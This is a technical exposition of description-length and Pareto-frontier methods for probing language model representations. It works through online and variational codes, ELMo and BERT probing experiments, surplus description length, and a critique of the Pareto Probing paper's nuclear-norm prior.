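$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{online}}] = n\,H(Y \mid R) + \sum_{i=0}^{S-1} (n_{i+1} - n_i)\,\mathrm{KL}_i,$$

where $n_0 = 0$ and $\mathrm{KL}_i$ is the average error of the probe used for block $i+1$ (for the first block, of the uniform distribution). Only the second term can differ between two lossless encoders, and it depends on how quickly the probe learns.

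Voita and Titov also use the online code to estimate the cost of the probe itself. They take the probe trained on all the data, compute its total loss on the same labels, and subtract this from the codelength:

$$\text{implied model cost} = L_{\text{online}} - L_{\text{final}}.$$

The final loss gives the number of bits per label needed to send the labels if Bob already had the trained probe. The rest of the online codelength is the implied description length of the model, the extra bits needed because he doesn't have it. On the graph, this is the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. If the final probe's loss is 0.2 bits per label for both A and B, the labels take 200 bits in each case, and the model's share is 230 bits for A and 480 for B. The uniform first block accounts for 180 bits of the model's share in each case.

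Calling this difference a model cost needs some justification, because an online code encodes only the labels, not the weights. Finzi and colleagues treat the same subtraction as a heuristic that gives a crude estimate of how much structure a model has learned. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the difference is, on average, at least the description length of the trained weights, provided that the network gives its training labels at least the probability that someone could assign to them from the inputs, the weights and the training procedure. This description length depends on how probable those weights are when the same algorithm trains on the same inputs with varying labels.

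The condition can fail when a network underfits, or when it memorises so thoroughly that its weights almost determine the labels. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, three badly underfitted networks had negative implied description lengths, although a real description length cannot be negative.

Memorisation can also inflate the estimate. If the final probe on A overfitted and its loss on the 1,000 training labels fell to 0.05 bits each, the estimate would rise from 230 to 380 bits even though the codelength had not changed. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the loss on test data instead, but Yang and colleagues point out that the result then depends on more than the training set.

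### The variational code

The variational code explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Alice and Bob first agree on a prior, $\alpha$, a probability distribution over possible weights. After training, Alice has a second distribution, $\beta$, which is narrower for weights that need more precise values. The code relies on the bits-back argument, which is easiest to follow with a single weight.

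Suppose the prior on a weight is uniform between −8 and 8, and the probe works equally well with any value in some interval of length 1. Alice picks a value from that interval on a grid with 1,024 points per unit. The prior allows $16 \times 1{,}024 = 2^{14}$ values, so sending her choice takes 14 bits. But 1,024 of those values work equally well, so she can use 10 bits of another message to choose among them. Once Bob has all the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, find the same interval and recover those 10 bits from her choice. Alice would have had to send them anyway, so the weight adds only 4 bits to the total. With a grid a thousand times finer, sending the value would take about 10 more bits, and Bob would recover about 10 more. The number of bits added depends only on how much narrower the interval is than the prior.

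The general formula works the same way. Alice draws the weights $\theta$ from $\beta$ and sends each of the $m$ weights with precision $\varepsilon$. This costs $-\log_2(\alpha(\theta)\varepsilon^m)$ bits, and Bob recovers $-\log_2(\beta(\theta)\varepsilon^m)$. The precision cancels, which leaves $\log_2(\beta(\theta)/\alpha(\theta))$. Averaging over $\beta$ and adding the cost of the labels gives

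$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i)\Big].$$

The first term is the code length of the probe, and the second is the expected code length of the labels. $\beta$ often has a mean and a variance for each weight, which gradient descent adjusts to minimize the sum of the two terms.

Training therefore makes a weight more precise only if this shortens the code for the labels by more than it increases the KL term. Blier and Ollivier show the effect on a small image classifier. With the real labels, about half of the total codelength came from encoding the weights. With random labels, which ordinary training can memorise, the total settled at the length of the uniform code and the weights held no information.

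The choice of prior can also shrink the probe. A sparsity-inducing prior favours weights at or near zero, and Voita and Titov use a method that applies such a prior to whole neurons. If encoding a neuron's weights takes more bits than the neuron saves on the labels, the neuron becomes little more than noise and the method removes it. The probe starts with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and the number of units left after training is a second, more concrete measure of its complexity.

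### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Alice and Bob agree on many things before Alice sends the first label, and none of these count towards the codelength. Two codelengths are comparable only if these agreements are the same for both.

Block sizes, for example, can change the comparison. If the blocks in the example ended at 500 and 1,000 labels, the first would take 1,000 bits to encode. The second would take about 100 bits with either representation, since both probes reach 0.2 bits per label after 400 labels. Both totals would be about 1,100 bits, so A would no longer have an advantage.

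The order of the data also affects the measured description length. If a newspaper corpus is left in its original order, the first blocks come from a few articles, which may suit one representation better than another. Bornschein and colleagues shuffle each dataset once and then keep that order.

The learning algorithm can have a large effect on code length. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) defines the algorithm to include the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings, and everything else needed to make a prediction. A probe that overfits its first few hundred labels can be very confident and wrong, and each label to which it gives a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits to the code. One of Blier and Ollivier's image networks predicted better than the uniform code after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses.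 Bornschein and colleagues reduce such losses by rescaling the network's scores so that its confidence matches its accuracy. With this and other changes to training, they got much shorter codes than earlier work had for the same image datasets.

Ignoring the length of the agreed algorithm is reasonable when both representations use the same one, but not if someone wrote the labels into it, which would reduce the codelength to almost nothing. Tuning is a much milder form of the same problem. If Alice tries 50 settings and tells Bob which one worked best, the message takes only 6 bits, and adding them to the codelength fully accounts for the choice.

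A variational code needs a prior instead of blocks. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that the choice of prior can be arbitrary. In the one-weight example, doubling the prior's width adds one bit.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

The shortest description of the labels is the shortest computer program that outputs them when given the representations. Its length is their Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. A practical code produces a description that may not be the shortest, so the length of that description plus the fixed length of the program that decodes it is an upper bound on this complexity.

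The online code can be longer than necessary because its first block uses no information from the representations, each later block is encoded with a probe trained only on earlier blocks, and the learning algorithm may miss a pattern that a short program could express. Pseudorandom labels are an extreme case, because a short program can reproduce them but a practical probe could not learn to predict them.

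The variational code is never shorter than an ideal Bayesian code with the same prior, and it is longer whenever $\beta$ differs from the exact Bayesian posterior, which is usually too complicated to compute. On one set of 50,000 image labels, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 89.0 kilobits and their best online code took 45.3, so the variational code was at least 43.7 kilobits above the minimum. Voita and Titov, whose two codes agree much more closely on probes, suggest that the large gap came from Blier and Ollivier's variational method.

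Shaw and colleagues trained a transformer to minimise a variational codelength, and the optimiser failed to find a solution whose codelength was thousands of times shorter than the one it reached. The task was parity, which asks whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A solution that they constructed by hand took about 870 bits to encode the model and made no errors. Training from random weights also reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but the resulting model took 2.8 million bits to encode and did little better than guessing on test strings outside the training distribution.

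Another learning algorithm might therefore encode B's labels in fewer than 680 bits. If it used fewer than the 430 bits that A took, the ranking of the two representations would depend on whether it also shortened the code for A.

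## What description length found, and the objections to it

Using ELMo, Voita and Titov tested codelength on the two comparisons that had been problematic for accuracy, real tags against random labels and trained encoders against untrained ones. Codelength nearly always gave the expected order, and it depended less than accuracy did on the choice of probe. But the variational and online codes sometimes give conflicting results, and the order of two representations can reverse as the dataset grows.

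### Real tags and random labels

The first experiment repeats Hewitt and Liang's control task for part of speech, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units and no dropout. Accuracy is in percent and codelength in kilobits. Layer 0 is ELMo's non-contextual word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Control | Variational code: real tags | Control | Online code: real tags | Control |
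|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe predicts the random labels more accurately than the real tags. A word's random label never changes, so a vector that identifies the word also determines the label. The real tag of "running" depends on the sentence, which a non-contextual vector doesn't encode. The random labels still have a longer codelength than the real tags, because the probe has to learn each word's label separately.

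The variational code also produces smaller probes for the real tags than for the random labels, because training removes neurons that add more bits to the code than they save. On layer 0, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random labels. On layer 1, they shrank to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random labels. Hewitt and Liang had searched by hand for probes small enough to be selective.

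The control task itself produces part of the contrast. No encoder can contain the random labels, so any code has to send the label of each word type at least once. The training set has tens of thousands of word types, and at several bits each, their labels take well over 100 kilobits. The codelength of the real tags is therefore more informative about ELMo, and it falls by almost half between layer 0 and layer 1.

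Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probe settings, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the real tags in all but the two settings with 50 units. Codelength was longer for the random labels in all ten. For the real tags, the variational code stayed between 159 and 163 kilobits on layer 0 and between 82 and 85 on layer 1. Codelength also varied little between random seeds, whereas layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed and lower accuracy with another.

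They conclude that measuring codelength requires no search for probe settings. That holds for the real tags within the range they tried, but none of the ten probes was linear. Codelengths for the random control labels also varied a good deal. On layer 1, the variational code ranged from 468 to 648 kilobits and was longest for the narrowest probes, which can memorise least. A researcher who measured selectivity as a difference between codelengths would still have to choose a probe size.

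The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers is disputed. The first has a shorter codelength and usually higher accuracy, but codelength doesn't establish why it does better. Conditional probing found that much of the first layer's advantage was information already in the word vectors, which an ordinary codelength includes.

### Trained and untrained ELMo

In the second experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced all the weights above them with random orthonormal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles. The comparison therefore measures what the trained layers add to the word vectors. It covers seven edge-probing tasks, in which the probe receives the vectors of one or two spans of words and classifies the span or the relation between them. In constituent labelling, for example, the correct label for "something bigger or deeper" is noun phrase. In coreference,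 the probe classifies whether two expressions refer to the same thing.

The table gives results for layer 1, again in percent and kilobits.

| Task | Accuracy: trained | Untrained | Variational code: word vectors | Trained | Untrained | Online code: word vectors | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 483 | 209 | 273 | 462 | 192 | 294 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,181 | 603 | 877 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
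| Dependency labels | 94.0 | 90.3 | 158 | 80 | 103 | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 34 | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 411 | 228 | 306 | 381 | 212 | 365 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Relations between nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

The trained layer has the shorter code on every task. On part of speech, the untrained layer's variational code is 31% longer, although its accuracy is only 2 points lower. Codelength looks much more sensitive here partly because the 31% is a relative change and the 2 points are an absolute one. The untrained layer's error rate is 4.3% and the trained layer's is 2.2%, so the errors nearly double. On all seven tasks, the error rate rises by a larger factor than the variational codelength does. The stronger argument for codelength is its stability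 across probe settings.

In this table, the trained layer is better than the untrained one by both codes, but how much the untrained layer helps depends on the code. On constituents, the trained layer saves 578 kilobits relative to the word vectors by the variational code, and the untrained layer saves 304, or 53% as much. By the online code, the untrained layer saves only 12% as much as the trained one. Voita and Titov write that the untrained model gains less than half as much from context as the trained one. This is true for constituents by the online code, but not for part of speech by either code. For coreference, the untrained layer shortens the variational code from 57.4 to 54.5 kilobits compared with the word vectors, but lengthens the online code from 60 to 65.

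On layer 2, the two codes also rank the encoders differently for coreference. The variational code takes 56.8 kilobits with the trained encoder and 54.3 with the untrained one, while the online code takes 55 and 65, respectively. Each code length is an upper bound on the shortest description, so the smaller one is the better estimate for each encoder. These estimates are nearly equal, at 55 kilobits for the trained encoder and 54.3 for the untrained one, even though the trained encoder's accuracy is nearly 2 points higher.

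Blier and Ollivier's variational codes for image labels were much longer than their online codes, but in the experiment with real tags, the variational code is 6 to 11% shorter on every layer. The tightness of each bound seems to depend on the task and the training method, so it makes sense to compute both codes when a conclusion rests on a difference of a few percent.

The size of the pruned probe is a poor way to distinguish the trained encoder from the untrained one. For part of speech on layer 1, the hidden layers shrank to 42 and 172 units with the trained encoder and to 50 and 228 with the untrained one. For constituents, the sizes are even closer.

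The implied model codelength is the part of an online code due to learning the probe. A low value can mean that the probe learned the task easily or that it hardly learned it at all, and only the total codelength distinguishes the two. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) computed the model codelength for a series of RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. As the amount of text grew, the codelength of the labels under the final probe fell steadily. But the model codelength was generally lowest for the untrained models, from which the probe could barely learn some of the properties even with all the labels.

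### When more data reverses the order

In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, representation A needed 430 bits and B needed 680. Suppose that B's probe then improves to 0.1 bits per label while A's stays at 0.2. B makes up 0.1 bits with each new label, so both totals reach 930 bits after 2,500 more labels. From then on, B has the shorter code. Neither representation has changed, but a researcher with 1,000 labels would choose A and one with 5,000 would choose B.

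*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) found such reversals in practice. It measured codelength for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest code, at 885 nats, compared with 1,009 for layer 1 and 1,018 for layer 2. With 474,838 words, layer 0 had the longest, at 92,403 nats, compared with 52,649 for layer 1 and 65,469 for layer 2. The ranking of representations by held-out loss also changed as the data grew.

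Their remedy is to fix the loss that counts as solving the task, rather than the number of labels. Let $L_i$ be the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on $i$ labels, and let $\varepsilon$ be the highest acceptable loss. Surplus description length adds up only the loss above this threshold:

$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max(0,\, L_i - \varepsilon).$$

The $\varepsilon$ sample complexity is the number of labels that the probe needs to reach the threshold:

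$$\varepsilon\mathrm{SC} = \min\{\, n : L_n \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

On a graph of loss against the number of labels, the first measure is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at $\varepsilon$, and the second is the point where the curve meets that line. If the probe keeps improving with more data, neither measure changes once there are enough labels for the loss to reach $\varepsilon$. With fewer labels, the calculation gives only a lower bound, so the researcher knows it is too early to rank the representations.

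In the extended example, at a threshold of 0.3 bits, A has a surplus of 190 bits and a sample complexity of 200 labels, while B has a surplus of 440 bits and a sample complexity of 400 labels. At a threshold of 0.15 bits, B has a surplus of 530 bits and a sample complexity of 1,000 labels, but A never reaches the threshold, so its surplus is infinite. The ranking of A and B now depends on the threshold instead of the size of the dataset.

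Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw input and using its loss as $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1 nats on the part-of-speech task, the 461 words gave only lower bounds on the surplus. With the larger set, the surplus was 2,765 nats for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, but layer 0 still didn't reach the threshold.

A threshold suits an engineer who knows how accurate a system has to be. It is harder to justify for a claim about what an encoder represents, because no particular loss marks the point at which an encoder represents part of speech. A researcher making such a claim could publish the full learning curves alongside the codelengths, so that readers can see whether the curves cross. A codelength from one dataset also shouldn't serve as a benchmark for a dataset of a different size.

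Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that their measures still depend on the probe and its learning algorithm, and suggest combining several algorithms. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* develops this idea into a description-length score. It combines the predictions of several probes and can switch between them as the data arrives. Switching can shorten the code because a small probe may predict best after a few hundred labels and a larger one after many thousands. The experimenter still has to choose which probes to include.

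### Test words that the probe has already seen

Another objection is that the test sets, rather than the use of accuracy as the measure, caused the near-ties between trained and untrained encoders. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 edge-probing datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can label them from memory. They removed these repeated items and compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions of the same models.

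On the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech data, they classify 97% of the test items as solvable by exact memorisation, by which they mean that the span occurs in training with only one label. The true share must be lower, because giving each word its most frequent tag is right only about 90% of the time. The figure probably counts every test word that also occurs in training. If so, the filtered test set is the remaining 3%, about 1,600 words that do not occur in training.

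On those words, a linear probe reached 83.3% with trained BERT and 24.8% with random BERT. A probe with one hidden layer reached 84.3% and 48.8%. In 11 of the 17 datasets, filtering lowered the random encoder's accuracy by a larger proportion than the trained encoder's. This is good evidence for Zhang and Bowman's explanation that probes on untrained encoders rely on memorised words.

It is weaker evidence that repeated items caused the near-ties. The percentage drops imply that, before filtering, the hidden-layer probe scored about 97% with trained BERT and 83% with random BERT. That 14-point gap was already much larger than the 2-point gap in Voita and Titov's results for ELMo. Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained each probe for only three passes through the data and, unlike Voita and Titov, also randomised the word vectors. Either difference could explain why their random encoders did worse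 even before filtering.

Filtering also fails to separate trained from random encoders on some tasks. On filtered Penn Treebank data, a linear probe that predicted whether two words have a dependency link scored 64.5% with trained BERT and 63.1% with random BERT. A probe with a hidden layer scored 86.7% and 80.1%, so the choice of probe still matters after filtering.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also question whether description length is necessary. They rely on the approximation that each parameter takes $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of labels. If two encoders get the same kind of probe and the same number of labels, the parameters take the same number of bits for both, so any difference in codelength comes from how well the probes fit. For a linear probe, this is a reasonable first approximation when there are far more labels than parameters. But it leaves out how precisely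 each weight has to be specified, which the variational code measures. It also assigns the same number of bits to a probe that learns real tags and one that learns random labels, although Voita and Titov's probes for the two tasks ended up with very different sizes.

The two methods are compatible, and the objection is not meant as a general criticism of description length. An online code already gives some weight to unfamiliar words, since many of the words in its early blocks are new to the probe. Where researchers know what a probe could memorise, filtering is simpler and its results are easier to interpret.

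### Whether codelength predicts behaviour

A measure of how easily a probe can extract a feature would be more useful if it also predicted whether a language model relies on that feature after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it does. A fine-tuned BERT may conclude that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer" because both sentences contain the same words, even though probes can extract who followed whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues proposed that the model relies on word overlap because it is easier to extract, unless the training data contains enough examples in which overlap gives the wrong answer.

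They first trained a small LSTM on sequences of ten numbers. During training, the presence of the number 2 nearly always coincided with the correct label, but only another feature determined it. They varied this target feature, and used the online code to measure how hard each feature was to learn:

- Detecting the number 2 took about 0.4 kilobits, and detecting the number 1 took 0.29. When the number 1 was the target, the network learned to ignore the 2 once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 without a 1.
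- Detecting whether the first number equals the last took 398 kilobits. With this target, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples counted against it.

The 398 kilobits are more than a uniform code would need, because the networks overfitted the early blocks and assigned high probability to wrong labels. The figure is still useful for ranking the features, but not as an estimate of the shortest description.

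Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and an LSTM on 20 sets of generated English sentences, where the target was a grammatical rule and the misleading feature was something like sentence length or tense. They report statistically significant correlations between relative codelength and which features the models used. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained by reward and reports that this training favors features that are easier to extract.

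This supports the idea that ease of learning matters, but it doesn't directly validate codelength as a probing measure. Lovering and colleagues did not freeze the encoder when they computed codelength, so they measured how easily the whole network learns a feature in fine-tuning, which is close to what they wanted to predict. They also saw similar trends with a measure based on held-out loss.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and tried several ways of changing the training data to reduce gender bias. They then froze the fine-tuned vectors and used an online code to measure how easily a probe could extract gender from them, with higher compression meaning easier extraction.

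As one measure of bias in the predictions, they compared how often the model correctly identified women and men in each occupation, then correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. They measured this correlation after fine-tuning, and again after retraining only the classification layer on top of the fixed encoder.

| Training data | Compression of gender | Correlation after fine-tuning | Correlation after retraining the top layer |
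|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Examples dropped to balance men and women | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Examples repeated to balance men and women | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping examples more than halved the correlation but hardly changed the compression. Compression correctly indicated that gender was still easy to extract from the encoder, and most of the bias came back once the top layer was retrained. But low compression does not guarantee a low correlation. Removing names and gendered words gave the lowest compression, yet the correlation stayed at about 0.7. Orgad and colleagues found that CEAT, an established measure based on distances between word vectors, could not distinguish most of these models. They compared compression only with CEAT, so we don't know whether ordinary probe accuracy would also have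 shown that gender was still easy to extract.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied the online code to nearly 400,000 biographies and every layer of several encoders, with an untrained version of each encoder as a baseline. Compression of gender fell through the lower layers and below the untrained baseline, then rose to its highest value in the final layer. They suggest that the models first suppress gender and later reconstruct it. A simpler explanation for the dip is that trained layers preserve less detail about individual words, such as "he" and "she", than random layers do. Zhang and Bowman found the same for information about neighbouring words.

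They also compared ways of reducing the bias. Swapping gendered words in BERT-large's original training data cut the final layer's compression from 23.1 to 12.0, but swapping them during later training cut it only to 20.3. In BERT-base, later training with extra dropout raised the final layer's compression from 23.5 to 24.6.

In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) used online codes to study small transformers that learn to inflect words in seven languages. They asked whether the vectors for individual sounds encode features such as voicing, which distinguishes *b* from *p*. Features that depend on nearby sounds were easy to extract from these vectors. Vowel harmony, a rule in Turkish and Hungarian that the vowels of a word must match, was easier to extract from the encoder's contextual vectors. Models trained only to copy words did at least as well as the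 inflection models on the individual sounds, so learning to inflect can't explain why those features were extractable.

Each language has few sounds, so Astrach and Pinter combined vectors from networks trained with different random seeds and included each example three times. Copies can shorten an online code artificially, because a copy in a later block takes few bits to encode if the probe has already trained on the same vector. Compression stayed below 1 when the labels were shuffled, but this rules out the effect only if all copies of an example still shared a label after the shuffle.

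Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probe Amazon's forecasting model Chronos for the frequency of simple waves, and run a similar control with a random label for each example. An online code scores each block before the probe trains on it, so this control, like shuffled labels, can detect leaks but not memorisation. Pagani and colleagues write, however, that compression on it would indicate memorisation. To test whether Chronos uses the frequency information, they remove everything a linear probe could read about a frequency band from each layer in turn, and measure how far the frequency of the model's forecasts shifts.

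*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* applies the online code, used earlier for probes, to the fine-tuning of whole language models. The goal is to study whether fine-tuning teaches a model a new ability or brings out one it already had, which accuracy alone may not show. The measure is the online codelength minus the number of labels times the final model's test loss. This is close to surplus description length, but it replaces the threshold $\varepsilon$ with the final model's test loss, so researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold or knowing the best achievable loss.

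The paper uses simplified models of learning to show how the two cases could differ. If the model already has the ability, a few examples may be enough to identify which of its skills the task needs. If it has to learn many separate concepts, each new example contributes more until the training data nearly covers them all, and less after that. With independent random labels, nothing the model learns would help on test data, and the paper derives an expected excess of zero. That assumes the model's test loss stays at the level of guessing. A model that memorised the labels and became confident in its predictions would have a higher test loss, and its excess description length would be negative.

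## Pareto probing: accuracy and complexity as two objectives

A codelength combines a probe's errors and the difficulty of learning the probe into one number, so two very different probes can have the same codelength. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues instead treat accuracy and complexity as separate objectives. They train many probes on each representation, plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity, and compare the most accurate probes at each level of complexity. The plot shows whether a representation does better with simple probes, complex ones or both. The choice of complexity measure can reverse the ranking of two representations, and so can the method of reducing the plot to a single number.

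### Why neither objective is enough

Looking only for the most accurate probe is ordinary engineering. With part-of-speech probes on BERT, for example, it means looking for the best tagger that takes BERT's vectors as input. As the mutual information argument showed, this search also can't distinguish one lossless encoder from another, which Pimentel and colleagues take as a reason not to maximise accuracy alone.

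Minimising complexity alone also fails. The simplest linear probe has weights of zero and makes the same prediction for every word, whatever the encoder. Among slightly more complex probes, the comparison favours one-hot vectors, which encode only the word's identity. An earlier experiment had limited the rank of a linear map and found BERT ahead of ELMo at every rank, but it had no one-hot baseline. When Pimentel and colleagues added one, the one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy for very simple probes in all five languages they tested. They explain that a word's identity is the best single clue to its tag, that a very simple probe can use little else, and that a one-hot vector encodes the identity as directly as possible. If simplicity were the only criterion, one-hot vectors would therefore count as a better representation of grammar than BERT.

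### Dominance, frontiers and hypervolume

One probe dominates another if it is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto frontier consists of the probes that no other probe dominates. Suppose a researcher has trained six probes on two representations, with complexity measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Representation | Complexity | Accuracy | On its representation's frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
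| A | 0.2 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A | 0.5 | 0.80 | Yes |
| A | 0.6 | 0.75 | No |
| A | 0.9 | 0.85 | Yes |
| B | 0.1 | 0.70 | Yes |
| B | 0.8 | 0.78 | Yes |

A's probe at complexity 0.6 is off the frontier because its probe at 0.5 is simpler and more accurate. Neither representation dominates the other, because B's probe at 0.1 dominates A's simplest probe and A's probe at 0.5 dominates B's more complex one. B is the better choice for a complexity budget below 0.5, and A is better for a larger budget.

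To compare representations by a single number, Pimentel and colleagues use the hypervolume, which with two objectives is the area under the frontier. Let $a(c)$ be the accuracy of the best probe whose complexity is at most $c$, or zero if there is no such probe. With $C$ as the highest complexity considered,

$$\text{hypervolume} = \int_0^{C} a(c)\,dc.$$

The curve is a staircase, so the area is a sum of rectangles:

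- For A, it is $0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.1 \times 0.85 = 0.585$.
- For B, it is $0.7 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.78 = 0.646$.

B therefore scores higher on the range from 0 to 1. Now suppose the complexity measure goes up to 3, but nobody has trained any more probes. The extra range adds $2 \times 0.85$ to A's area and $2 \times 0.78$ to B's. Dividing each total by 3 to return to a scale from 0 to 1 gives 0.762 for A and 0.735 for B. A overtakes B when the upper bound passes about 1.87.

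The bound matters this much because the normalised area is the average accuracy over the range, with every complexity budget weighted equally. A longer range gives more weight to large budgets, where A is better. A bound has to be chosen, since the area would otherwise be infinite. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) uses the same kind of area to compare ways of constructing metrics, and also measures it from a chosen reference point.

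The scale of the complexity axis has a similar effect. If the researcher squares every complexity in the example, the probes stay in the same order and the range still runs from 0 to 1, but A now has the larger hypervolume, 0.74 to 0.72. Dominance requires only that the probes be ranked by complexity, whereas hypervolume also requires meaningful distances between their complexities, which few measures guarantee.

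A single probe can also change the area a lot. Without its probe at 0.1, B's area would fall from 0.646 to 0.156. *Pareto Optimization to Accelerate Multi-Objective Virtual Screening* (2023), which uses hypervolume to assess searches for promising drug molecules, reports that the measure's sensitivity to outliers makes results vary a lot between repeated experiments. Pimentel and colleagues ask researchers to show the curves along with the area, because the area alone reduces the analysis to one number again.

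### Four measures of complexity

Two of the paper's measures apply only to linear probes and depend on the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ of the weight matrix $W$. These are the factors by which $W$ stretches or shrinks its input along a set of perpendicular directions.

The rank of $W$ is its number of nonzero singular values. A probe of rank 2 reduces BERT's 768-dimensional vector to two numbers before scoring the tags. Pimentel and colleagues keep the rank at or below $r$ by writing $W$ as a product of two thinner matrices, $W_l^\top W_r$, each with $r$ rows. A probe of rank 1 is severely limited because it reduces the vector to a single number $z$, and every tag's score is a fixed multiple of $z$. Unless the probe also has a constant for each tag, it can predict only two tags, one when $z$ is positive and the other when $z$ is negative.

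The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values:

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i.$$

Rank changes in whole steps, which makes it awkward to minimise by gradient descent. The nuclear norm is the closest convex substitute, and a researcher can add it to the training loss as a penalty,

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*.$$

A larger $\lambda$ produces a simpler and usually less accurate probe. The norm depends on the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, so doubling every weight doubles the norm but leaves the rank unchanged.

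The other two measures work for any kind of probe because they test how much the probe can memorise. For the label-shuffled measure, the researcher shuffles the labels across the words of the training text, trains a new probe with the same settings, and records its accuracy on that training data. A control task instead measures accuracy on held-out text. For the fully shuffled measure, the researcher also shuffles the words, so the encoder's vectors come from word sequences without grammar. Pimentel and colleagues include this measure because random labels may be easier for a network to memorise when the inputs have structure.

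Both memorisation measures depend on the vectors as well as on the probe. Non-contextual embeddings such as fastText give "the" the same vector at every occurrence, so no probe can learn that its shuffled label is "verb" in one sentence and "noun" in another. At best, the probe can predict the label that "the" received most often. BERT gives each occurrence a different vector, so a large enough probe can memorise every label. The same network can therefore count as more complex on BERT than on fastText, which tends to push fastText's frontier towards the simple end of the plot and enlarge its area.

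### The objection to description length

One reason Pimentel and colleagues give for not relying on description length is that, in a two-part code, the number of bits needed to send the probe depends on a prior over its weights, and the experimenter chooses the prior. If the prior puts half its probability on one particular matrix, sending that matrix takes 1 bit, however many weights it has. They write that a researcher can always "hack" the prior to favour some probes over others, in ways unrelated to intuitive complexity.

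This is a fair objection to a two-part or variational code, but it applies less to the online code, which needs no prior over weights. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the online code can compare probes of any kind. Choosing rank or nuclear norm also determines in advance which matrices count as simple, much as choosing a prior does.

The paper also tries to show that its nuclear-norm penalty is a special case of description length. It proposes the prior

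$$p(W) \propto \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert_*^2\big)$$

and states that this is a matrix normal distribution, in which the weights are independent and each follows a bell curve with variance $1/\lambda$. The proof relies on the identity

$$\lambda\lVert W \rVert_*^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(W^\top(\lambda^{-1}I)^{-1}W\big),$$

which is false in general. The right-hand side equals $\lambda \operatorname{tr}(W^\top W)$, or $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared singular values. That sum is the square of a different norm, the Frobenius norm, which is also the sum of the squared weights. The squared nuclear norm has additional terms:

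$$\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i\Big)^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

The squared Frobenius norm and the squared nuclear norm of a matrix are equal only when its rank is at most one. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 4, the squared Frobenius norm is 25 and the squared nuclear norm is 49.

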